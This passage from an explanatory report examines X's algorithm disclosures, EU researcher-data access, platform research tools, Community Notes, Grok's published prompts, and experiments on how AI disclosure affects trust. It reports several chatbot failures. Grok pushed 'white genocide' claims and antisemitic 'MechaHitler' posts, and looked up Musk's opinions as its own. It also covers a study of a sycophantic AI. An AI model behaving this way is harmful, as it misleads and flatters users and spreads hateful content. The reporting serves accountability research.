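score = c<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub>p<sub>n</sub>

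Tweets with higher scores appear higher in the feed. X calls the coefficients "weights", but they are a few settings that staff can adjust, unlike the weights inside a trained model. In 2023 a reply that drew an answer from the tweet's author counted 75 times as much as a retweet, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The system also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan warns that this did not give those tweets two to four times as many readers, because reach also depends on how users respond, and only Twitter could have measured the effect on reach.

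Readers of the code also found that the system labelled tweets by whether the author was a Democrat, a Republican, a "power user" or Elon Musk, the company's owner, which Twitter had not announced. Comments in the code described the labels as a way to measure whether changes hurt one group more than another, Fortune (2023) reported. Musk claimed not to have known about them. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that the measurements went into the system Twitter had used to decide whether to launch new features. Staff could therefore have used the labels to protect users from political bias, or to make sure that no change reduced Musk's audience. Outsiders would have needed records of the launch decisions to tell which.

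On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the code of a new ranking system within a week and to update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X published it on 20 January, but the next update described in its notes came nearly four months later. The new system uses a transformer, the type of model behind modern chatbots, adapted from xAI's Grok. X withheld the trained model, the training data and, this time, the coefficients. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, outsiders could see that a reply counted in a post's favor and a block counted against it, but not by how much.

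The January release revealed less to outsiders than the one in 2023, even though the system had become harder to understand. Engadget quotes Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, as saying that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" and said it gave a false impression of allowing oversight, in effect accusing X of open-washing. X could fairly reply that no other major social network had published even this much.

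X released more during the year. In notes dated 15 May, X (2026) described a small trained model that outsiders could run. Because it had only two layers, it could help them learn how the program works but not what the full model would recommend. On 15 July Musk pledged to publish the company's entire codebase after a security review. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, notes that earlier such offers had fallen short. A much larger release followed on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site, reports that this release included the coefficients, the filters and the code X uses to train its ranking model.

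| | March 2023 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking code | Published | Published | Published in more detail |
| Code for training the models | Published | Demonstration version | Published |
| Coefficients | Published | Withheld | Published |
| Safety filters | Partly published | Mostly withheld | Partly published |
| Trained model in actual use | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
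| Real training data | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

X estimated that the August code was 10 to 15 times larger than its previous release, according to Global Dating Insights' *X opens more of its ranking algorithm code to the public*. The additional code shows how a platform can "shadowban" a post, which means reducing its audience without telling the author. X's filters label posts for spam, hateful language, graphic violence and many other things. Antipov explains that some labels leave a post visible to the author's followers but stop X from recommending it to strangers. The author still sees the post and gets replies from regular readers, but new readers stop arriving.

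X also began testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels on their account and posts from the past month. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes X as wanting people "to be able to answer for themselves" whether a platform was limiting their reach. Users whose summary shows no labels still have to trust that X is reporting accurately. But the tool shows users which labels they received, which they can't learn from the code because it contains only the rules for applying labels. In September, X also started telling users when local laws had made their posts less visible, according to *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026).

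### Does disclosure help people game the system?

X said it had left out the coefficients in January "for security reasons". The usual argument for withholding them is that people who know what a ranking system rewards can imitate it. For example, Google's founders explained in 1998 that their search engine treated links to a page as votes for it, and website owners were soon buying and trading links. They would probably have discovered the value of links eventually by experimenting, but publication made that unnecessary.

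People made many attempts to exploit X's code. After the January release, one post telling users how to increase their reach got more than 350,000 views, although Thickstun told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had published. After the August release, Malk told readers in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, "One report can destroy your entire post." These posts show that people wanted to game the system, but not that anyone succeeded.

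Malk's warning was in fact a misreading, which X corrected the next day. The published coefficient is 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, so it is tempting to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. But the system multiplies the coefficients by probabilities, and X said that the predicted probability of a report is on average over a thousand times lower than that of a like. Suppose a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post, a 0.4% chance of replying and a 0.004% chance of reporting it. With a coefficient of 5 for replies, the score is

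0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.004 − 234 × 0.00004 = 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.009 ≈ 0.031.

The possibility of a report lowers this score by about a quarter. Antipov adds that, according to comments in X's code, a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it, and counts only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. If this is accurate, a group that shares a link in a private chat and reports the post together should achieve little, even if it knows the coefficients.

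X's conduct also weakens the security argument. It published the coefficients less than seven months after refusing to, so either the risk had been small or X had since dealt with it. X could also measure the risk better than anyone else, by comparing how much manipulation it detected before and after each release.

The argument for withholding is stronger for the filters that detect spam and abuse. A spammer with a copy of a filter can rewrite a message in private until it passes, as the hackers in Anthropic's 2026 report did with security products, and the platform sees only the final version. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code and a weak source, says that X blanked out several cutoffs for how severe a violation must be and withheld the instructions it gives the AI that classifies posts. In 2023, Twitter also withheld the training code for most of its safety filters.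 Withholding these details is sensible if X lets someone else check them in confidence.

Narayanan does not think gaming is an argument against transparency in principle, because platforms can detect it and make their systems harder to manipulate. Doing so takes staff, and Narayanan notes that Twitter had dismissed many engineers by 2023.

### Researcher access under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead gives researchers data about what happens on a platform. It applies special rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 entitles researchers to data for studying "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections.

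Under Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can ask a platform directly for publicly visible data, such as posts. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect personal data, but they don't have to work at a university. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to request data that the public can't see, under Article 40(4). For this, they must belong to a research institution and promise to publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, which has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or explain why it won't. The platform can propose changes to the request, but it can't automatically refuse by citing commercial interests, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure computer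 environment from which they can't remove the data.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, and €40 million of this was for obstructing access to public data. A committee of the US House of Representatives later released the decision with parts blacked out. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, summarise what the Commission found:

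- X read the eligibility rules too narrowly and rejected people for being outside the EU.
- It had no procedure for judging applications during the first five months of the duty, and in May 2024 it accepted only 4.7% of them.
- It set quotas that were too small for research.
- Its terms forbade researchers to scrape the site, which means collecting what it displays with a program of their own.

X had objected on data protection and confidentiality grounds, but it sold the same access to anyone for $5,000 a month, which makes it hard to believe that the data was too sensitive for researchers.

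In mid-July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting these failures. X promised free access, quicker decisions and "appropriate volumes of data", and agreed to state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data. It has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an outside auditor will then examine the results. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had called the plan "overall inadequate", and that the Commission accepted it only after clarifying the main requirements.

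They point out that the plan does not define "appropriate volumes" and that X could still block scrapers by technical means. They also fear the auditor will only check whether X has an application form and a fee waiver. A better audit would sample what users see on X and test how much of it researchers can obtain.

### What Meta's and TikTok's research tools leave out

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) had already made this comparison for two other companies. They set up one dummy account on Instagram, which Meta owns, and one on TikTok. The Instagram account browsed recommended posts for almost four months before the 2024 US election, and the TikTok account did so for seven weeks around the 2025 German election. A program saved everything the platforms sent to each account, more than 4,000 posts in all. The researchers then looked for the same posts in Meta's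 and TikTok's research tools.

Researchers could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. Meta's tool had long provided full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49.35% of the Instagram posts came from smaller accounts. Meta's ranking system was recommending posts from these smaller accounts to strangers, even though Meta probably regarded the accounts as unimportant.

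Meta has since lowered the threshold twice, to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 in November 2025. These thresholds would have excluded 11.45% and 2.47% of the posts, respectively. Bekavac and Palmieri gave the figure of 49.35% in July 2026 without mentioning these changes, so their article makes this gap look larger than it now is. The changes also show that Meta could have included the smaller accounts earlier.

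TikTok and Meta give researchers much less information about a post than they send to an ordinary user's browser. In July 2023 another team counted 186 data fields for a TikTok video on the web and only 32 in the research tool. Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 fields for a single Instagram post, of which Meta's tool supplied 100. The names of some missing fields suggest they record whether Meta had attached a warning, restricted sharing or detected AI-made content, but Meta doesn't document them, so this is partly a guess. If it is right, researchers can study what users posted but not how Meta responded.

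Both tools also limit how much data researchers can collect. Meta allows 1,000 queries and 500,000 comments a week, but the ten most discussed posts in the sample had 240,000 to 3.2 million comments each. A team studying a coordinated attack in the comments could use up its weekly allowance on one post.

*TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test that found gaps TikTok's rules did not explain. The researchers started with about 260,000 videos from volunteers' viewing histories. About one in eight was publicly visible but missing from the research tool. The missing videos included advertisements, posts from accounts with millions of followers, and TikTok's own announcements, including its chief executive's appeal against a proposed American ban, which had more than 30 million views. The tool gave no reason for any failure, and the team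 could tell missing videos from deleted ones only by scraping TikTok's website. A researcher who relied on the tool alone would not have known that public videos were missing. The team had not set out to accuse TikTok of hiding anything, and a technical fault could explain part of the loss.

### Why the most important posts go missing

The posts that matter most for detecting misuse are the most likely to disappear from the platforms' research tools. If a platform removes a post for fraud or incitement, its tool stops supplying it. People who run propaganda campaigns may also delete their own posts once the posts have served their purpose. TikTok can take 48 hours to add a new video to its tool, and Meta can take up to four days to add a new account, so a post that disappears sooner never appears there. Researchers who saved a copy may not be able to keep it. Meta sends them lists of posts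 to delete, and TikTok requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete any posts that are no longer available.

Suppose users see 1,000 posts, 100 of which belong to a manipulation campaign. The platform removes 60 of the campaign's posts, and 90 of the other 900 disappear for ordinary reasons. A researcher who collects the remaining posts a month later finds 40 campaign posts among 850 and concludes that manipulation made up 4.7% of what people saw, when the true share was 10%. The researcher also can't tell whether the platform removed the 60 posts within minutes or after a million people had read them, or whether it removed any innocent posts by mistake.

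Bekavac and Mayer's figures fit this pattern. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, and at least 7% of these had been played more than a million times. At the last check, 46% of the political posts were unavailable, compared with 21% of the rest. The overall rate implies that only about a tenth of the posts were political, so the comparison depends on a small group. The researchers could not tell whether TikTok had removed a post or its author had deleted it or made it private.

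TikTok and Meta have a reasonable argument for making researchers discard deleted posts, because someone who regrets a video has an interest in its disappearing everywhere, including from a university's computers. The argument is weaker for posts that the platform itself removed for breaking its rules, especially if they had already reached a large audience. Vetted researchers could study those posts under Article 40(4) in a secure environment. The EU also runs a public database where platforms record their moderation decisions almost as they make them. It shows how many posts a platform restricted for fraud, but nobody can use it to judge whether those decisions were right, because it contains the reasons for them and not the posts.

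### Community Notes and Grok's prompts

Outsiders can check one X feature, Community Notes, much more thoroughly. It lets volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the program that decides which notes to display, so anyone can download them and rerun the calculation.

The program looks for notes that people with different views both find helpful. In its basic version, it estimates each rating as

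rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>.

Here μ is the average rating, i<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater is, and i<sub>n</sub> is how helpful the note is apart from its viewpoint. The last term is large when the rater's viewpoint f<sub>u</sub> matches the note's viewpoint f<sub>n</sub>. Suppose all raters are equally generous and fall into two camps, with viewpoints +1 and −1. A helpful rating counts as 1, an unhelpful one counts as 0, and μ is 0.4. If only the +1 camp rates a note helpful, the best fit has f<sub>n</sub> = 0.5 and i<sub>n</sub> = 0.1. If both camps rate it helpful, f<sub>n</sub> is 0 and i<sub>n</sub> is 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.40 for i<sub>n</sub>, X would display only the second note.

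X publishes the formula and data behind Community Notes, so an outsider who suspects it of suppressing a correction can calculate whether the note should have appeared. Researchers have also used the data to show that most proposed notes never appear publicly. Knowing the formula doesn't make the system easy to game, because a group still needs approval from people who usually disagree with it, or a convincing set of fake accounts. However, outsiders can't tell whether each rater is a different person, because the volunteers appear under pseudonyms.

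xAI's disclosure about its chatbot, Grok, was less complete. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in its public replies on X, even when people had asked about something else. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. It promised closer supervision and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where readers can see each published change and its date.

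In July 2025, readers of Grok's published prompt noticed that xAI had added a line telling the chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI deleted the line. Because the prompt's history was public, outsiders could identify a likely cause almost at once. xAI later blamed a different piece of code, which it said had been feeding the chatbot outdated instructions. If that is correct, the line that readers had found was not the main fault.

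Two other faults came from how the model reasoned and searched, so nobody could have predicted them from the prompt alone. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes xAI's explanation of both. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" joke. When they asked for its opinion, it reasoned that it had none and looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompt to stop this and published the new wording.

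### Which parts a check needs

What an outsider has to see depends on the suspicion.

| Suspicion | What an outsider needs | How far the disclosures went |
|---|---|---|
| The operator broke its own published rule | The rule, the inputs and the results | Far enough for Community Notes |
| The operator gave the system secret instructions | All the instructions, and proof that they are the ones in use | Partway for Grok, without the proof |
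| The ranking favours one side | The trained model and real data, or a large sample of what users saw | Not far enough in X's code, partway with dummy accounts |
| The operator removed the wrong posts, or acted too late | The removed posts, with dates, audiences and reasons | Not far enough in the research tools |

How much a platform releases is a poor guide to how useful the release is. X published a lot of code in August 2026, but outsiders couldn't calculate the ranking of a single real post because X didn't release the trained model. Community Notes needs much less code, and outsiders can reproduce its results because X also publishes the inputs. Narayanan argues that data matters more than code for ranking in general, since two different programs trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one program trained on two sets of data.

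X's users also can't rule out that the published code differs from the code in use, as Cal.com's did. Musk's July promise to open the codebase included letting third parties verify that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would be more useful than another large release of code. If xAI sells access to the model that the Grok chatbot on X uses, outsiders can do a rough version themselves by sending that model the published prompt with a question and comparing its answers with the chatbot's. A consistent difference would suggest that something besides the published prompt is shaping the chatbot's replies.

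Each audit of the research tools depended on comparing the official data with evidence the company had not selected, which came from dummy accounts and volunteers' viewing histories. The right to scrape therefore matters even if the official tools improve.

### How AI models differ from platforms

Most content on a social media platform is public, and outsiders can open accounts to see what the platform recommends. Chatbot conversations are usually private, so a researcher can use dummy accounts to test how a chatbot answers but can't see a criminal's exchanges with it. Outsiders can therefore detect some misuse on a social network themselves, but they depend almost entirely on the provider to detect it on a closed AI service. People noticed Grok's fault in May 2025 quickly because, unusually, the chatbot was replying in public, where they could compare its answers.

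A chatbot is easier to test than a social media feed. Anyone can send a chatbot the same request many times and change one word, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek's R1. A feed depends on the user's history and on what other people are posting, so two accounts rarely see the same thing and nobody can repeat an earlier test exactly.

The risks of publishing the trained model also differ. X's ranking model is of little use to a criminal without X's posts and users, and the main objection to releasing it is that it might expose people's private behaviour. A language model doesn't depend on one platform, and anyone who downloads it can misuse it. X's experience with its coefficients is therefore poor evidence that publishing a powerful language model's weights would be equally harmless. It is better evidence about system prompts and usage rules, which an AI company can publish without releasing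 the model.

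## Does more disclosure raise or lower trust?

An AI company can publish its system prompt or usage rules at little risk, but it can't be sure that people will trust it more. Experiments on disclosure seem to contradict one another, partly because participants in some experiments read how an algorithm had reached its result, while those in others learned only that somebody had used AI. Researchers have hardly studied how people react when they learn that anyone can download and inspect a model.

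### Explaining how a system works

Some students in a university course noticed that their teaching assistant marked more harshly than the others. They calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but got upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec based an experiment on this episode, with 103 students in an online course.

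The students graded one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the results to allow for harsh, generous or careless graders. Kizilcec randomly divided the students into three groups. In the first, 39 students saw only their final grade. In the second, 34 students also read a short explanation of the adjustment. The other 30 read the explanation and saw the grades their peers had given and how the algorithm had changed them. The students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to be fair. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted students as disappointed if their final grade was more than two points below the grade they had given their own essay.

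| What students saw | Average trust, grade worse than expected | Average trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and peers' original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Across all the students, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust. Kizilcec concluded that the amount matters only to people the system has disappointed, and that a moderate amount restores their trust but more takes it away again.

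A sample of 103 people is small for this conclusion. The published statistics imply that about half of the first and last groups were disappointed, or only 15 to 20 students in each. Kizilcec tested whether disappointed and satisfied students differed within each group, but not whether the explanation raised disappointed students' trust. If half of the middle group were disappointed too, a rough 95% confidence interval for the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 runs from −0.1 to 1.5, so there may have been no rise. The fall from 3.72 to 2.77 is a little more certain, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.8. The gap between disappointed and satisfied students also closed partly because satisfied students who read the explanation trusted the system less than those who saw only a grade. The experiment is a good reason to consider people's expectations, but it can't establish that a moderate amount of information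 is best.

Kizilcec offers two explanations for the pattern. One is procedural fairness, the idea that people will accept a bad result if they think the procedure was fair. Seeing the original grades may have drawn students' attention from the procedure back to the result. The other is information overload, which fits the finding that students given the most information said they understood the system less than those given only the explanation. The explanation also described the algorithm as a correction for biased graders, so students may have responded to that reassurance rather than to the information.

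A larger experiment, *Explanations that backfire*, tested a similar idea on 573 people. They judged AI systems that decided which patients to treat first or predicted which offenders would reoffend, and received no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. Opaque explanations lowered trust, and simple ones had stronger effects on trust and understanding than detailed ones, which supports the overload theory. But the explanations didn't change how fair people thought the systems were, which counts against the procedural fairness theory, at least for people who aren't being graded themselves.

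An algorithm that seems too simple can also put people off. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) asked 509 people to forecast demand for ten products from charts of past sales, then showed them an algorithm's forecasts and let them revise their own. The researchers gave some participants no explanation of the algorithm. They told others that it averaged the last ten periods, and told the rest that it was a neural network and gave them the calculations needed to reproduce its forecasts. All participants saw the same forecasts from the algorithm.

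The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (algorithm's forecast − first forecast).

Someone who first guesses 800, sees a forecast of 1,000 and settles on 900 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

| | No explanation | Explained as an average | Explained as a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
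| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 7 | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Average forecast error, in units | 111 | 135 | 107 |

People relied least on the method they understood best. They discounted the algorithm's advice when they thought it too simple for the task, but not when they thought it too complex. Discounting it was a mistake, because the algorithm forecast the average, which was the best forecast available for this kind of data. Copying the algorithm would have given an average error of 66.

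Technical disclosure can therefore impress people without giving them any information about quality. The neural network's advice was no better than the average's, but people gave it 50% more weight. A company may gain trust in the same way by explaining how sophisticated its model is, whether or not the model works well.

### Saying that somebody used AI

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, managers, analysts, artists, investment funds and others. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in those who disclosed that they had used AI than in those who did not.

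*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes research with more than 5,000 participants in which disclosing AI use lowered trust. Students' trust fell 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, investors' trust fell 18% when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell 20%. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result. The drop was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but they still trusted people less after the disclosure.

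The wording of a disclosure may affect how much it lowers trust. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted".

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. Similarly, Long found in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that trust in the source of public health messages fell substantially when readers learned afterwards that AI had been used. But readers of professional-quality messages didn't suspect AI if nobody told them.

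This gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, even though getting caught loses more trust than disclosing it. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of clients' trust by disclosing and 30% by getting caught. Hiding it has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of getting caught is below two-thirds, and the results from Long's readers suggest that the chance is often much lower. Schilke and Reimann's later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), therefore argues that a rule requiring disclosure needs strong enforcement. Without it, honest people take a penalty that others can avoid by staying quiet.

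The same paper examines why disclosing AI use lowers trust. In its main experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half learned that the director had written it with ChatGPT. Their average trust in the director was 2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other half. Schilke and Reimann attribute the difference to lost legitimacy, meaning that the director no longer seems to act as people think someone in that job should. In their account, people notice that using AI is unusual for the task, then doubt the director's sincerity and commitment to the job, and so trust the director less.

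A second experiment with the same design produced the same pattern. But the researchers measured these doubts with a questionnaire instead of varying them, and a participant who disliked the director for any reason might have given low marks on every question. People also particularly expect a human touch in a dismissal letter. Still, the theory usefully predicts that the penalty should shrink as using AI becomes normal.

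Some other evidence fits this prediction. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analysed 990 evaluations of writing and found that trust fell most for social and personal messages. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant, and some appreciated the help it had given the writer.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) reports the opposite result: telling readers that AI had helped to write research summaries raised their trust and their ratings of quality. Readers who didn't know who had written a summary looked for robotic phrases or words such as "delve" instead of judging the science. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes an earlier finding called the "Replicant Effect", in which suspected AI use lowers trust even when people wrote everything.

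The effect of a disclosure probably depends on what readers would otherwise assume. Learning that AI was involved lowers trust among readers who assumed a person wrote the text. If readers already suspect AI, a clear statement settles the question and shows that the writer is being honest. As AI writing becomes more common, more readers will start out suspicious, so disclosure may lower trust less than it did in the experiments of 2025.

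### How much detail readers want

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) compared short and long notices about AI in news articles. They recruited 40 people but dropped six who said they had not noticed or read the notice in at least one session, despite being told to read it. The remaining 34 read four articles with no notice, then eight more with either a one-line notice or a detailed one that listed what the AI had done, described human checks and gave an address for reporting errors.

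After each article, readers rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was, and could spend a token to see its source. After each session, they decided whether to subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| | No notice | One-line notice | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

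Only the detailed notice lowered trust. The drop in questionnaire scores was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles, where the average fell from 9.94 to 9.18. Trust in political articles hardly changed. The overall drop in subscriptions was not quite significant, but it was significant when the notice said AI had written most of the text. The percentages imply that 18 people saw detailed notices and that only four of them subscribed.

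The design leaves other explanations open. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so tiredness or a growing suspicion about the experiment could have lowered later scores. The detailed notices also attributed more work to the AI, so readers may have reacted to its larger role rather than to the length of the notice. For lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the detailed one said that AI had helped with structure, language and fact-checking.

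Even so, 22 of the 34 said they preferred the detailed notice, and 11 preferred the short one. Most of those 11 suggested a short notice that readers could open for more detail. This design seems sensible, although many of the people the details might concern would not read them.

Prajod and colleagues describe a trade-off between trust and readers' wish for transparency. Readers can prefer the notice that makes them more wary without being inconsistent, because they may want the details to help them decide how much to trust the article. Similarly, used-car buyers want to see the repair history even though it often puts them off.

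### What happens when people learn that a model is open?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers describe the same AI model to some people as open and to others as closed. Users learn something about how a system works from an explanation, but from a label such as "open weights" they learn mainly that other people can inspect it. They then have to judge whether anyone has inspected it and what they found. Researchers therefore can't use the experiments on explanations and notices to predict how people would react to the label.

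*The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest test. The researchers described a fictional sleep app to 240 people and asked how willing they were to give it sensitive health information. Each person read that the information would be processed by a human expert, an AI system whose reasoning people could follow, or an AI system whose reasoning they could not. Willingness to share did not differ significantly between the groups. People who trusted AI in general were more willing, especially if they had read about the transparent system. Transparency may therefore mostly encourage people who already trust AI. But the participants had no data at stake, and a company can make a system easy to follow without giving outsiders access to it.

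Open science is a useful parallel because there, too, the public is expected to value access that only experts will use. *Trust in (open) science* (2025), a conference abstract, notes that people say they trust research more if scientists follow open practices, such as publishing their data. In experiments, though, these practices didn't affect people's trust in particular studies. The abstract suggests that people may not know enough about the practices. The same could easily be true of "open weights", a term many chatbot users have probably never heard.

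Researchers could cheaply test how describing a chatbot's openness affects trust. They could give everyone the same chatbot but tell one group that it was closed, a second that anyone could download it, and a third that independent experts had downloaded it and found particular faults. The chatbot would give some correct and some incorrect answers, so the researchers could measure whether people became better at judging which to accept. A higher trust score in the second group alone would show only that the word "open" increases trust.

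### Is lower trust a harm?

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned the link between openness and trust in her 2002 Reith Lectures on BBC radio. The BBC's *A Question Of Trust* (2002) summarises her fourth lecture as arguing that transparency may not improve trust and may even create new ways to deceive the public.

O'Neill argues that trust suffers mainly from deception. People can keep secrets without deceiving anyone and can publish a great deal while still misleading readers, so ending secrecy helps only if it makes deception harder. Sometimes it makes deception easier, because people who know that the public will read their documents write more guardedly and leave out anything awkward. Publishing a lot of information also does little for readers who can't judge it or check where it came from. O'Neill wants people to trust those who deserve it, which requires evidence they can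 assess.

Secrecy and deception can be hard to separate in practice, because a company that hides its records also hides any evidence of its lies. METR could correct OpenAI's first account of its agents' motives only because OpenAI let it read the agents' records. Still, publication alone is not enough. The records helped because METR had the skill and time to study them and could say publicly what it had found.

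*Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* (2025) distinguishes merely disclosing information from making it publicly accessible, and both from accountability, in which the public can criticise and impose sanctions. It warns that each can backfire differently. O'Neill's criticism applies most strongly to mere disclosure. A company that publishes a long safety report has disclosed something, but it becomes accountable only if someone can find the report's mistakes and the company faces consequences for them.

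If the aim is calibrated trust, researchers should measure how closely users' expectations match a model's performance, rather than the average level of trust. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and another 60%, and users at first expect 75% from both. After seeing test results, they expect 85% from the better model and 65% from the worse one. Their expectations are now off by 5 percentage points instead of 15, but average trust is still 75%, so an experiment that measured only the average would find no effect from disclosure.

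To tell whether a loss of trust is justified, researchers have to know how reliable the system is. Haubitz and colleagues knew how reliable theirs was, so their result is good evidence of harm. Their participants trusted the simple average less once they understood it, and their forecasts got worse. Kizilcec did not measure whether the students' adjusted grades were accurate, so it is unclear whether the students who lost trust were right to do so.

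The 13 experiments on disclosing AI use are harder to judge. A client may reasonably suspect that a designer who uses AI puts in less effort, and people whose AI use is exposed by someone else have given others a reason to doubt them. But participants also penalised people who had used AI only for proofreading, which is weak evidence about the quality of their work. Some of the lost trust therefore looks like prejudice against AI.

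Sometimes trust should fall because a system has a known fault. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,610 people who used a sycophantic AI system, one that tells users what they want to hear. Some saw no label, and others saw a plain notice that the system was AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a stronger warning about the effects of sycophancy. The plain notice had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and made people a little less likely to say they would use the system again.

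However, the warnings lowered the trust participants reported but hardly reduced how much the system's advice swayed them. A company that published such a warning could truthfully say it had told users about the problem, while hardly protecting them from it. Fixing the fault would do more good, and outsiders with access to the model could check whether the company had done so.

Research on supply chains suggests that companies lose less trust by publishing disappointing test results than by staying silent, though they may fear the opposite. Kühne Logistics University's *Supply Chain Study* reports that transparency raises consumers' trust when the results are good, and advises companies that publishing mixed results is better than publishing none. Factory conditions differ from the safety of an AI model, but in both cases customers may wonder what a silent company has to hide.

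### Surveys and what people use

Surveys show that many people use AI without saying they trust it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark and Romania, which had the highest and lowest use of generative AI in the EU in 2025. In the three months before the survey, 48.4% of Danes and 17.8% of Romanians had used it. Yet in a separate survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, average trust in AI was 3.8 out of 7 in Denmark and 4.1 in Romania. Another survey found that 32% of Danes trusted ChatGPT, while 72% trusted the news. In the US, a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, cited in UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, found that 32% of people said they trusted AI.

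In KPMG's international data, trust in AI was most closely linked to confidence in the organisations that develop AI and the rules that govern it (a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.11 for people's knowledge of AI and training in it). This is a correlation, and people who like AI may view its developers more favourably as a result. But if this confidence does affect trust, a credible inspector may raise trust more than a better explanation of how models work.

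These surveys cover AI in general or a single product, so they are only indirect evidence about trust in AI companies. They also don't compare opinions of open and closed developers.

Companies may choose a model for reasons other than trust, so their purchases are not necessarily better evidence of trust than polls. In April 2026, two US House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Airbnb was using Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the committees' letter to the company quotes its chief executive as saying that Qwen was "fast and cheap" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In the letter, the committees warn that Chinese models censor and manipulate information. They also wrote to the maker of Cursor, a programming tool, because one of its models was reportedly built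 on an open-weight model from Moonshot (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*).

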